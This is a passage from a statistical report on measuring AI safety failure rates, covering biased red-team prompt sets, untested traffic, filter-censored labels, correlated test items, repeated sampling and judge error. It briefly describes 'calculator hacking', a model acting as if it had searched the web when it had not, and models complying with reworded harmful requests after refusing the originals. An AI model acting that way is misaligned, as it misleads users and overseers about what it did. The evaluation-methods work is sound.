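The calculation also assumes that the evaluators count the same replies that led the red-teamers to keep the prompts. If they collect fresh replies, the result depends on how consistent the model is. The rate is still 9.2% if the model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, but it is only 1% if the model fails on every prompt with probability 1%, because a prompt that produced an unsafe reply the first time is then no worse than any other. Most models lie in between, so knowing that the factor is ten isn't enough to correct a rate based on fresh replies.

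### Prompts that broke an earlier model

Developers often reuse prompts that broke one model to test its successor. The successor's failure rate on the set depends on how much its failures overlap with the earlier model's. Suppose both models have a risk of 1%, and each always gives the same reply to a given prompt. The table shows the successor's expected failure rate.

| Overlap between the two models' failures | Only failing prompts kept | Failing prompts ten times as likely to be kept |
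|---|---|---|
| Both fail on the same prompts | 100% | 9.2% |
| Their failures are unrelated | 1% | 1% |
| They have no failures in common | 0% | 0.92% |

The test greatly overstates the risk of a successor with the same weaknesses. But if the developer has trained the successor on the earlier model's failures, it may pass every item and still fail on 1% of P. With 1,000 prompts in the set, the exact binomial bound would then be 0.30%, less than a third of the true risk. It is therefore safe to assume that a hard test won't understate the risk for the model that the red-teamers attacked, but not for its successor.

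The filtering also distorts comparisons between the two models. In the table, the earlier model fails on every prompt in the strictly filtered set, so an equally risky successor with unrelated failures appears to cut the failure rate from 100% to 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar effect in a test where attacker models generated prompts designed to jailbreak past GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than GPT-6 Astra, which the card describes as expected because the attackers had targeted earlier models.

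OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results for one model on both a selected and a representative set. On difficult conversations about harassment, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's outputs were unsafe. On a sample of ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially violate the harassment policy. The first figure is about 320 times the second, but this ratio does not estimate c, because the difficult set contains only conversations relevant to harassment, whereas the traffic sample also includes unrelated turns.

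A developer could try to learn the correction from earlier releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. For each category of disallowed content, they fitted a line relating the logarithm of earlier models' rates on the difficult set to the logarithm of their rates in real use, then used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. A simulation in which GPT-5.4 answered a uniform sample of past user conversations came closer to the rate after release in 6 of 9 categories.

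They also ran a simpler test of whether each set of prompts could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts gave the right direction 7 times, about as often as chance would, and the uniform sample 12 times. This is a small number of cases, all from one company's models. On average, the uniform sample was also no more accurate than a forecast that GPT-5.4's rates would equal the previous model's. It did better mainly where rates had changed a lot.

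### How current sets were built

OpenAI's *Production Benchmarks* are difficult conversations from real use. OpenAI described them in the GPT-5 card as "representative of production data", but explained more clearly in the GPT-5.5 card that it built them around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The items were therefore selected based on earlier models' outcomes. Another set in the same card contains conversations selected by users, who had flagged them for factual errors.

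*Thomson* (2026), a report on continual training of large models, describes a safety suite of 3,867 base prompts and 7,300 attack variants in seven risk categories. Its makers fixed these items before any tested model answered, and left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies because such attacks cannot be the same for every model. Selection therefore depended on recorded features, not on the tested models' failures. But some of the prompts come from public datasets, whose makers may have kept prompts that worked on older models.

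Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, found 56 safety claims in the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Prompts could test 29 of them. The researchers looked for matching prompts in SORRY-Bench, a public set of unsafe requests, and produced 1,836 reworded versions without looking at the tested models' answers. This too is selection on recorded features, but it left 12 of the 29 testable claims without a matching prompt, even though the benchmark covered the same broad topics.

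| Item set | Selection | What a rate for P would require |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Production Benchmarks | On the outcome, for earlier models | The keeping factor and the overlap between old and new failures |
| OpenAI's conversations flagged by users | On the outcome, for earlier models | How often users flag errors and correct replies, and the overlap |
| *Thomson* suite | On risk category; no adaptive attacks | Category shares in P, random choice within categories, a limit for adaptive attacks |
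| SORRY-Bench prompts used by Moshood and colleagues | On the documented claim; 12 claims without prompts | The share of P that each claim covers, random choice within claims, a limit for the rest |

### Meng's identity

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Xiao-Li Meng (2018) gave a formula that covers every form of selection. It applies to a finite population of N members, such as a pool of N conversations, each with a fixed loss ℓ. Let s be 1 for a conversation in the test and 0 for the others, so the average of s over the pool is the sampled share, f = n/N.

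The test average is the pool average of sℓ divided by the pool average of s. Subtracting the pool risk gives

R̂ − R_pool = avg(sℓ)/avg(s) − avg(ℓ) = ( avg(sℓ) − avg(s)·avg(ℓ) ) / avg(s)

The numerator is the covariance of s and ℓ over the pool. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of s is √(f(1 − f)), and we write σ for that of the losses. Dividing by f leaves

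R̂ − R_pool = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ

This is exact for any test set, because the derivation only rearranges the definition of the error. Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*. It is positive if failing items are more likely than others to enter the test.

Suppose 1,000 items come from a pool of a million, the pool risk is 1%, and ρ is 0.005. The second factor is √999, or 31.6, and σ is √(0.01 · 0.99), or 0.0995. The error is 0.005 · 31.6 · 0.0995 = 0.016, so the measured risk is about 2.6% instead of 1%. A random sample of the same size would have a standard error of 0.31 percentage points.

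In this example, a correlation of 0.005 means that failing items were 2.6 times as likely to be selected as passing ones. Even the factor of ten from earlier corresponds to a correlation of only 0.026, because the test contains such a small share of the pool. It is therefore better to compare the correlation with what arises by chance in random sampling, which is typically about 1/√(N − 1), or 0.001 here. Meng shows that the error, measured in standard errors of a random sample, is exactly √(N − 1) · ρ, which is 5 in this example.

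Whether a larger test reduces the error depends on what stays the same as the test grows. The next table gives the error in percentage points for the same pool.

| Items | Standard error of a random sample | Error if ρ stays at 0.005 | Error if failing items stay 2.6 times as likely to be selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.6 |

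If the correlation stays constant as items are added, the error shrinks but remains five standard errors. If the selection factor stays constant, the error doesn't shrink, and at 100,000 items it is 53 standard errors. A constant selection factor better describes a team that keeps collecting prompts in the same way. The team's confidence interval narrows around the wrong value, which Meng calls the *Big Data Paradox*.

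His example is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and having one's answers recorded, meaning that Trump voters were slightly less likely than others to appear in the data. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, give an estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the identity to a poll for the 2024 election. It finds that the error, measured in standard errors, grows in proportion to √n if the correlation and the sampled share of the population stay fixed.

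The same calculation gives a *bias-aware* effective sample size, which *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) defines as the size of the random sample whose estimate would have the same mean squared error. For the 1,000 items above, it is 40.

Negative correlations are more dangerous for a safety claim. In the example, a ρ of −0.0032 is enough to keep all 10,000 of the pool's failures out of the test. The evaluators would then report a limit of 0.30% when the true risk is 1%. A developer who fixes known failures and keeps testing with the same prompts produces a negative correlation.

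Evaluators cannot estimate ρ from the test, because s is 1 for every item in it. They can calculate it afterwards if they learn the true rate from another source. *Big data, big problems* (2021) describes how researchers did this for COVID-19 vaccination surveys, using official counts of people vaccinated. A developer could do the same by comparing old test results with a random sample of traffic. Meng suggests using past correlations as a guide to plausible values in the next study, but they may not hold for a new model trained on the old failures.

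*Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) describes two ways to correct for selection bias. *Inverse sampling* draws a subsample from the large dataset so as to counteract the original selection, and *survey data integration* combines the dataset with a proper survey. Both methods need information from outside the selected set.

### Limits when part of P is untested

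If evaluators have no items from a share u of P, they can still assume the worst about it. Write R_t for the risk in the tested part. The risk in the untested part is between 0 and 1, so

(1 − u)·R_t ≤ R ≤ (1 − u)·R_t + u

The economist Charles Manski developed a general theory of such limits, known as *partial identification*. Counting every long conversation in Case B as a failure applied the same idea.

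Suppose the model has no failures on 1,000 random items from the tested part, so its failure rate there, R_t, is at most 0.30%. If the untested share u is 1%, the limit on the overall failure rate R is 1.3%, and if u is 5%, it is 5.3%. Testing more items from the tested part can lower these limits to 1% and 5% but no further.

Even careful evaluations often leave a large part of a product's use untested. Williams and colleagues sampled uniformly from ChatGPT conversations, but they excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, API use, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. If such traffic made up a fifth of a product's use, the worst-case limit on the whole product's failure rate would be above 20%, even if the sample contained no failures.

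Evaluators can lower the limit only by assuming something about the untested part, for example that the model fails there at most ten times as often as in the tested part. With u = 5%, this assumption reduces the limit from 5.3% to 0.43%. Evaluators should state the assumption next to the result, because nearly all the improvement comes from it.

### Limits on unknown weights

The same approach works when every part of P has some items but nobody knows the weights w = P/Q. Suppose the evaluators are willing to claim that no weight exceeds some cap Γ. The risk is the average of wℓ under Q, so it is at most Γ times the failure rate q:

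R ≤ Γ·q

After 1,000 items with no failures, the limit is 0.90% for Γ = 3 and 3.0% for Γ = 10. This assumes the items are independent draws from Q, whatever Q is.

If the evaluators can also claim that no weight is below 1/Γ, they get limits on both sides. The average weight under Q is 1. Passing items therefore contribute at least (1 − q)/Γ to that average, which leaves at most 1 − (1 − q)/Γ for the failing ones. That remainder is exactly R, and so

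q/Γ ≤ R ≤ min( Γ·q, 1 − (1 − q)/Γ )

If a model fails on half the items in a red-team set, a cap of 3 puts the risk between 17% and 83%. The set therefore provides very little information about the failure rate in use, even under a fairly strong assumption about how the items were chosen.

Evaluators may prefer to report how large Γ would have to be to overturn their claim. A claim that R is below 1%, based on 1,000 items with no failures, holds for any Γ up to 3.3. Readers can then judge whether some kind of situation might be more than 3.3 times as common in use as in the test.

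If the evaluators know part of the weights, the cap needs to cover only the unknown part. In Case A, the known weights for risky and ordinary requests gave a limit of 0.59% after a test with no failures. If the choice of prompts within those two categories could be off by a factor of 2, the limit doubles to 1.2%.

Justifying a value for Γ is the hardest part. Williams and colleagues provide some evidence on how far rates can differ between sets of conversations. They drew 100,000 conversations at random from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and had newer models answer them. The misbehaviour rates predicted from these answers differed from the rates after release by a factor of 2.44 on average across categories. For predictions from recent OpenAI traffic, the factor was 1.75.

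A cap on the weights has to be large enough for the worst case, not just the average one. For GPT-5.4, the predicted rate of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and the real environment, so a cap on the weights would not have been the right correction. But a team that had multiplied its estimate by 3 for safety would still have underestimated the rate by a factor of 7.

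### Labels only for what a filter lets through

Sometimes evaluators see every prompt but learn the outcome for only some of them. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores because developer-side filtering blocked prompts before they reached the models. These scores are good evidence about the filtered product but give no information about how the models would have answered the blocked prompts.

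*Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback* (Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh, 2024) studies this problem, using as its main example a bank that observes repayment only for people it lends to. The bank starts with a random sample of n past borrowers, including m with credit scores below its current threshold. It then collects k more results, all from people above the threshold.

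The harm-score filter creates the same situation, with high and low scores exchanged. Suppose a team wants to know the distribution of scores among harmful prompts so it can calculate the share the filter would miss at any threshold. It has n random harmful prompts, m of which the current threshold blocks. After that, reviewers identify harmful prompts only among those that get through.

Yang and colleagues divide the data at the threshold. On each side, the items are an independent random sample of that side, so the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality applies. To join the two sides, they use the split in the initial sample, m/n, as an estimate of the true blocked share α. With a = |α − m/n| for the error in that estimate, the probability that the estimated distribution is off by η or more at any threshold is at most

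2·exp( −2m(η − a)²/b² ) + 2·exp( −2(n − m + k)(η − 2a)²/c² )

where b is the smaller of α and m/n, c is the smaller of 1 − α and 1 − m/n, and η must exceed 2a. The second term vanishes as k grows. The first term doesn't contain k, so no amount of data from the visible side can remove it.

With n = 1,000, m = 500 and an initial split that is exactly right, the margin at 95% confidence is 3.3 percentage points without later data and 3.0 points with unlimited later data. If the split is off by one standard error (1.6 points), these margins rise to about 6 and 4.5 points.

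Applying the plain inequality to the initial 1,000 prompts alone gives a margin of 4.3 points. The new theorem can therefore give a smaller margin only if the initial split is within about 1.2 points of its true value, which happens in a little over half of samples. The team can't check this because it doesn't know α. The theorem shows why data from one side can't answer a question about both sides, but the team may get a smaller margin by ignoring the later data.

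With *exploration*, the bank makes some loans below its threshold at random, which removes the source of the problem. In a second theorem, the error from the explored range shrinks to zero as data come in, and only scores below that range keep a permanent error. However, dividing the data into three parts loosens the bound. In a simulation with 8,000 initial items and 40,000 later ones, the bank had to accept about 10% of applicants in the explored range before the bound improved. At about 20%, the bound was nearly as good as if the bank had accepted all of them.

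Exploration is less risky for AI evaluators than for banks because evaluators can send a random 1% of blocked prompts to the model in an isolated environment, where no user sees the reply. Every blocked prompt then has a known, positive chance of selection, so the evaluators can use the weighted estimates described earlier.

Yang and colleagues also bound the gap between the true and observed error rates of a classifier with a threshold. This gap is at most the sum of the margins for the two classes, each multiplied by roughly that class's share of the population, plus three times the error in the estimated shares. On census data, with 1,000 initial records and 45,000 later ones, their bounds covered the true gap, but standard bounds that ignore the missing labels did not. The method requires an initial random sample that includes the censored side, and a team without one has only the worst-case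 limits.

Human review of test results can create the same gap. In the study by Moshood and colleagues, automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model refused a prompt but seemed to comply with a reworded version. Human reviewers confirmed only 19. Checking flagged replies removes false alarms, but it cannot show how many failures the classifiers missed. To estimate that number, reviewers would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged replies.

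### Sets built to find failures

Red-teamers can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that they build their test sets to find failures, not to estimate a rate. According to the card for GPT-6 Astra, its tests for users under 18 focus on difficult cases, and the results should not be read as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs. Williams and colleagues, who argue for representative samples, still call traditional evaluations crucial for stress tests and rare risks. They give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it, but a red-teamer who knows where to look may find it in a day.

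Selection probabilities don't matter when the purpose is to find failures. A single confirmed failure refutes the claim that a model never does something, however the evaluators found that failure. The 19 confirmed cases in the study by Moshood and colleagues contradicted 6 of the 9 documented claims that the researchers could test by checking for refusals. A developer can also fix a failure without knowing how common it is.

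The defence doesn't apply to the items a model passes. If a new model passes every prompt that broke its predecessor, the developer has learned that those failures are gone, or at least rarer. This doesn't show that the model is safer in use, and the 7 correct directions out of 13 at OpenAI suggest that such sets predict this poorly. OpenAI lists selection bias among the weaknesses of traditional evaluations and says it may make them less informative about how often misbehaviour occurs in deployment.

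A developer with access to user traffic can serve both purposes with one sample. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations where misbehaviour is most likely and then correcting for the bias. As in active testing, the developer has to record each conversation's probability of being drawn.

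## Items that depend on one another

A test set can match P in every category and still contain much less information than its size suggests, because its items are related. If a model fails on one wording of a request, it will probably fail on another, so the second result adds little. The number of failures then varies more from test to test than it would under a binomial distribution, and upper limits on the failure rate that assume independent items are too low.

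Safety tests contain many kinds of related items. The *Thomson* suite turns 2,590 of its 3,867 base prompts into *families* by adding attack variants, such as the same request in Base64. Ten replies to one prompt are related because they share that prompt. Agent tests also reuse scenarios. *HarnessSafe* (2026), a benchmark for agents that keep files and memories between tasks, builds its 328 cases from fewer designs and states that cases from one design are not independent samples. Neighbouring conversations in a log share the day's news and perhaps the same user. If one judge marks every reply, its errors can affect the whole test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a guide to reporting evaluations, asks evaluators to state what they assume about such dependence and how their conclusions would change if those assumptions were wrong.

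### Swapping whole clusters

A *cluster* is a group of items with a common origin. Suppose a test has C independent clusters of m items each. The symmetrisation proof then fails at the step that swaps single items, as it did for the item copied 1,000 times.

The repair is to draw imaginary clusters in the same way as the real ones, toss one coin per cluster, and swap all m items together. Since the clusters are independent, this leaves the joint distribution unchanged. For any one model, the difference between the two samples is then an average of C terms between −1 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality applies with C in place of n. The count of patterns is the same as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

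R ≤ R̂ + √( 8 ln(2G(2n)/δ) / C )

The number of items now appears only inside the logarithm. For the copied item, C is 1 and the bound correctly places no useful limit on the error.

For a single fixed model, evaluators can treat each cluster's failure rate as one graded loss. Suppose they draw 50 templates at random and fill each with its own 20 topics. Hoeffding's margin is then 17 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for 1,000 independent prompts. If the model has no failures, evaluators can also use the exact binomial bound by counting a template as failed if any of its prompts fails. The model's risk cannot exceed the share of templates that fail in this sense. After 50 templates without a failure, the upper limit on that share is 5.8%, compared with a limit of 0.30% on the model's risk after 1,000 independent prompts without a failure.

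The martingale argument for items chosen one after another does not solve this problem, because it bounds the average expected loss given the past. Once a model has failed on one wording, its expected loss on the next is no longer R.

### The design effect

These bounds allow for the worst case, in which all items in a cluster pass or fail together. If they agree only partly, the test is worth more. Let ρ be the correlation between the losses on two items in the same cluster. For pass/fail losses it is

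ρ = ( Pr(second item fails, given that the first fails) − R ) / (1 − R)

so it is 0 if the first result says nothing about the second, and 1 if the two always agree.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all pairs. Write σ² for the variance of one loss. The n losses contribute nσ², and each loss has m − 1 partners in its cluster, which adds n(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

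variance of R̂ = (σ²/n) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor on the right is the *design effect*, a term from survey statistics. The effective sample size is n divided by it. For clusters of different sizes, m₁ to m_C, the number of partners has to be averaged over items, and the design effect becomes

1 + ρ · ( (m₁² + … + m_C²)/n − 1 )

Large clusters count heavily here because most of the items with many partners are in them.

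The *Thomson* suite has 11,167 cases in 3,867 families, an average of 2.9 per family. According to its published composition, 1,277 families have one case, 100 have two, 1,750 have three and 740 have six. The families with six cases are a fifth of all families but contain 40% of the cases. The table shows how much these unequal sizes matter.

| Correlation within a family | Effective cases, if all families were equal | Effective cases, with the actual sizes |
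|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,167 | 11,167 |
| 0.1 | 9,400 | 8,600 |
| 0.5 | 5,700 | 4,500 |
| 1 | 3,867 | 2,830 |

If every family passed or failed as a whole, the suite's effective sample size would be smaller than its 3,867 families, because the pass rate gives a family of six prompts six times the weight of a single prompt. Averaging over families would avoid this, but it would estimate a different quantity, with less weight on attacks.

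*Thomson* reports a pass rate of 93.35% for its large model in reasoning mode. The usual 95% interval has a margin of 0.46 percentage points if the cases are independent, 0.73 with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.92 with a correlation of 1. The model ranks third, 0.27 points behind GLM-5.2. Both models answered the same cases, so a paired comparison might have a smaller margin than the separate scores, but calculating that margin requires the results on individual cases.

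All of these figures are based on the assumption that the families are independent of one another, which is how the report describes them. That assumption may be wrong, because one language model wrote all 2,590 base prompts that have variants, and its prompts for the same risk may closely resemble each other.

### How large the correlation is in practice

Evaluators with item-level results don't have to assume a value for ρ. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which estimate the covariances from the data:

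SE² = (naive SE)² + (1/n²) · Σ (ℓ_i − R̂)(ℓ_j − R̂)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster. If one item in a cluster scores worse than average whenever another does, the products are positive and the standard error grows.

He computed both errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has each mathematics problem in several languages. The last two columns follow from his ratios if all clusters in a benchmark are the same size.

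| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error divided by naive error | Implied correlation | Effective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 | 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 | 710 |

Miller's threefold increase comes from questions that share a passage in DROP, although the software package *evalci* (2026) attributes it to repeated sampling of the same item. The correlations vary too much, even between two reading tests, for one value to serve all benchmarks. MGSM is perhaps the benchmark most similar to a safety suite with attack variants, since it also presents each problem in several forms. At MGSM's correlation, the *Thomson* suite would be equivalent to about 6,100 independent cases. That correlation may not apply to the suite, however, because attacks are meant to change the result,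 while translations are meant to keep the difficulty the same.

*TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests tool-using agents against attackers who adapt during the conversation, reports uncertainty at the level of its 17 scenario families. For its standard attack, its AFR measure averages 39.3% over six assistants, with an interval from 24.3% to 54.8%. If all 910 scored results were independent, the interval would run only from about 36% to 42%. Comparisons are more reliable than individual averages because both sides face the same families. A stronger attack raises AFR by 17.0 points, with an interval from 6.4 to 29.8, and it does better than the standard attack in all 24,310 ways to split the families into groups of eight and nine.

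Clustered standard errors are reliable only when there are many clusters, and like naive standard errors, they are zero when a model never fails. Evaluators can still count each cluster as one trial and use the exact binomial bound.

For tests with few clusters, Bowyer and colleagues propose a hierarchical Bayesian model. Each cluster t has its own success rate θ_t, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ), where θ is the overall success rate and d controls how similar the clusters are. The correlation within a cluster is 1/(d + 1). Their program draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from a prior, weights each pair by the probability of the observed results under that pair, and computes the interval from the weighted values of θ. The prior for d is fairly cautious, with a 63% probability that the correlation exceeds 0.5. A test with no failures provides little information about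 the correlation, so the interval then depends heavily on the prior for d.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar statistical model for benchmarks made up of several tasks. This model pulls the estimate for a task with few items towards the estimates for the other tasks, which makes the estimates less erratic. This is sensible for average accuracy, but in a safety test it could make the estimated failure rate too low for a small category where the tested model really is worse.

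### Items that overlap without forming separate groups

If the evaluators put the *same* 20 topics into all 50 templates, two prompts are related when they share a template or a topic. A chain of related pairs then links every prompt to every other, so the whole test is a single cluster and the cluster bounds give no information.

Svante Janson found a bound for dependent items in 2004. It uses a *dependency graph*, in which each item is a point and lines join related items. Two sets of items with no lines between them must be independent. The evaluators in the example can divide the 1,000 prompts into 50 batches of 20 so that no two prompts in a batch share a template or a topic. The prompts in each batch are then independent, so Hoeffding's proof works within the batch.

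Hoeffding's bound for one batch also holds for the whole test, even though the batches depend on one another. The error of the whole test is the average of the 50 batch errors. Since the exponential function is convex, the exponential of this average is at most the average of the batch errors' exponentials. Hoeffding's proof requires a bound only on the expected exponential of the error, so the bound for one batch carries over. The margin of error is 27 percentage points, the same as for 20 independent items. If the model has no failures on any of the 1,000 prompts, it has none in the first batch either, so the exact binomial bound for 20 items gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the failure rate.

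In general, Janson's bound replaces n with n/χ, where χ is the *fractional chromatic number* of the graph. If all items belong to equally many batches, χ is the number of batches divided by the number of batches per item. For five tasks in a ring, each sharing a file with its two neighbours, at least three batches are needed if the batches can't overlap. If they can, the five pairs of tasks that share no file can serve as batches. Each task is in two of these pairs, so χ is 5/2. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009) notes that computing χ is NP-hard for general graphs but easy for many graphs with a regular structure. χ is never smaller than the size of the largest group of items that are all related to one another.

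For separate families, χ equals the size of the largest family, so the graph bound is looser than necessary when sizes differ. In the *Thomson* suite, it divides all 11,167 cases by six, although most families are smaller, and leaves 1,861. The cluster bound, which applies Hoeffding's inequality directly to the families, gives the margin of 2,830 independent cases, the same number as a correlation of 1. For one fixed model, the margin is 2.8 percentage points with the graph bound and 2.3 with the cluster bound. The cluster bound is therefore the better choice when families are separate, and the graph bound when they overlap.

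Janson also proved a version that accounts for variances. *Concentration Inequalities in Locally Dependent Spaces* (2012) notes that this version is better for sums of variables with small variances, which include counts of rare failures. Usunier, Amini and Gallinari used the same division into batches in 2005 to prove uniform bounds for whole classes of models, and *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* used it to prove PAC-Bayes bounds. The survey *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (2022) extends the argument from sums to other functions of the items that can be divided similarly.

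### Logs ordered in time

In a log of conversations, perhaps no two items are strictly independent, so the dependency graph would connect every pair. But the dependence usually fades with time. The *mixing coefficient* β(*a*) measures how much remains after *a* steps. It compares the conversations up to a given point with those at least *a* places later, and equals the total-variation distance between their actual joint distribution and the one they would have if the two groups were independent.

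Bin Yu's method of *independent blocks*, published in 1994, divides the log into blocks of length a and keeps every second block, leaving the dropped blocks as gaps. Treating the μ remaining blocks as independent changes the probability of any event by at most (μ − 1)·β(a). Mohri and Rostamizadeh later used this to prove uniform bounds in which μ replaces n.

If evaluators divide 10,000 consecutive conversations into blocks of 100 and keep every other block, they have 50 blocks. When β(a) = e^(−a/10), treating those blocks as independent uses up 49 · e^(−10), or 0.2 percentage points, of the 5% error probability. Hoeffding's inequality for the 50 block averages then gives a margin of 17 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for 10,000 independent conversations. Longer gaps between blocks would use up less of the error probability but leave fewer blocks.

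For one fixed model, a simpler rule gives a tighter bound. If the evaluators keep only every hundredth conversation, they have 100 nearly independent items and a margin of 12 points. If the whole log contains no failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3.0%. Both methods are cautious. If the correlation between losses k places apart is also e^(−k/10), the design effect is about 20, so the average loss over the log has about the same variance as an average over 500 independent conversations. That is five to ten times the effective sample size used in either guarantee.

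*Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (2024) combines graphs with mixing. It assumes that the dependence between items fades with their distance on a graph, instead of disappearing beyond immediate neighbours. The method links every two items that are at most a chosen distance d apart, then divides the items into batches as before. In a log, each batch contains every (d + 1)th conversation.

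The weak point of these methods is that evaluators normally have to assume β(a). The basic results also require the distribution to stay the same throughout the log, so updating the model halfway through would invalidate them. Evaluators who have a complete log can avoid part of the problem by drawing conversations from it at random. The draws are an independent sample of the log even if the conversations are related, so the ordinary bounds apply to the log's average failure rate. The dependence between conversations matters only when evaluators generalise from that log to next month's traffic.

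### Many replies to the same prompt

A model's replies to the same prompt can vary, so several researchers have argued that one reply per prompt is not enough. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four sampling temperatures. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label.

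Part of this variation comes from mixing temperatures. When only the seed changed, 5% to 12% of requests got different labels at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. Merging the partial compliance and refusal categories also lowers the average share of requests with mixed results, from 24.9% to 11.4%. The instability is concentrated on certain topics. In a closer study of Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests about copyright were unstable by Larsen's measure, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were.

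In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) did a calibration run that collected 100 replies per prompt at each temperature. The failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. In a companion paper, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), he explains that every reply not labelled safe and coherent counts as a failure, including gibberish. Some of the increase may therefore have nothing to do with harm. There he also calls independence between replies a practical approximation and warns that shared server conditions could make the error estimates too optimistic.

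Broadwater concludes that shallow tests, which sample few replies per prompt, substantially underestimate the risk, but this is often true only for a single prompt, not for the average over many. If the model fails on a prompt 5% of the time, three replies will show no failure in 86% of cases. Across many such prompts, a few will fail on the first reply, and their overestimates offset the underestimates from the others. Larsen finds that for Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matches the majority of 20 replies for 92.5% of requests. This is a good reason not to label individual requests from one reply, but it doesn't show that the overall failure rate is wrong.

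What repeated replies add to that overall rate depends on how consistent the model is. Moshood and colleagues provide data on this. They ran the reworded prompts from their 312 flagged cases four more times, and the automatic judges flagged about 80% of the new replies as well. The first run had flagged about 9% of the reworded prompts that counted in this analysis. By the formula above, the correlation between two replies to the same prompt is therefore

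(0.80 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) = 0.78

Repeated replies form a cluster like any other, so k replies to each of n prompts are worth

nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent results, which can never exceed n/ρ. With a correlation of 0.78, ten replies to each of 1,000 prompts are worth about 1,250 single replies to different prompts, and unlimited replies are worth 1,280.

The next table shows different ways to split 10,000 replies for a model with a 5% risk and the same correlation. The third column gives the standard error of the estimated failure rate on the prompts in the test, and the last column the standard error of the estimate for P.

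| Prompts | Replies per prompt | Error for these prompts (points) | Error for P (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.9 |

The third column reflects only the randomness of the replies, so it depends on the total number of replies. The last column also includes the variation between prompts, which only new prompts can reduce.

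Repeated replies still make sense when prompts are expensive. If a new prompt costs c times as much as one more reply and its judgement, the most efficient number of replies per prompt is

k = √( c · (1 − ρ)/ρ )

With c = 100 and a correlation of 0.78, this is about five. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 30.

Repeated replies to the same prompt are also necessary for claims about users who try again. The two assistants from the beginning of this report both have a 1% risk on a single attempt. If a user sends one request five times, the assistant that always fails on 1% of requests has a 1% chance of producing at least one unsafe reply, while the one that fails 1% of the time on every request has a 4.9% chance. Larsen found at least one fully compliant reply for 454 of the 3,504 pairs of request and model, and estimates that for half of these an attacker would need two attempts or fewer on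 average. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) shows how to estimate the risk from repeated attempts with few replies per prompt. It assumes that the prompts' success probabilities come from one shared distribution, such as a Beta distribution, and fits that distribution to the data from all the prompts. Evaluators can then calculate the chance of at least one failure in any number of attempts, though the result depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

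### One judge for every item

More items reduce the random error of a test, but they do nothing about a mistake that the judge makes throughout. Suppose a judge flags a share f of safe replies and misses a share g of unsafe ones. As the test grows, the measured rate approaches

R(1 − g) + (1 − R)f

instead of R. If R is 0.1% and f is 1%, the measured rate will be about 1.1% however many replies the judge reads. The false alarms may be completely random from one reply to the next. They still don't cancel, because when failures are rare there are too few misses to offset them.

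If the judge is fixed, the losses on different items can remain independent, and every bound in this section holds for the rate that this judge would report under P. The losses become dependent when evaluators treat the judge as one of several they might have used. Suppose the rates reported by different judges for the same model have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. All items in a test then share the same judge's deviation from the average rate, and this part of the variance doesn't shrink as n grows. For a model with a rate of 5%, an estimate from one judge is no more precise, even with unlimited items, than an estimate from about 119 independent items that each have a separately chosen judge.

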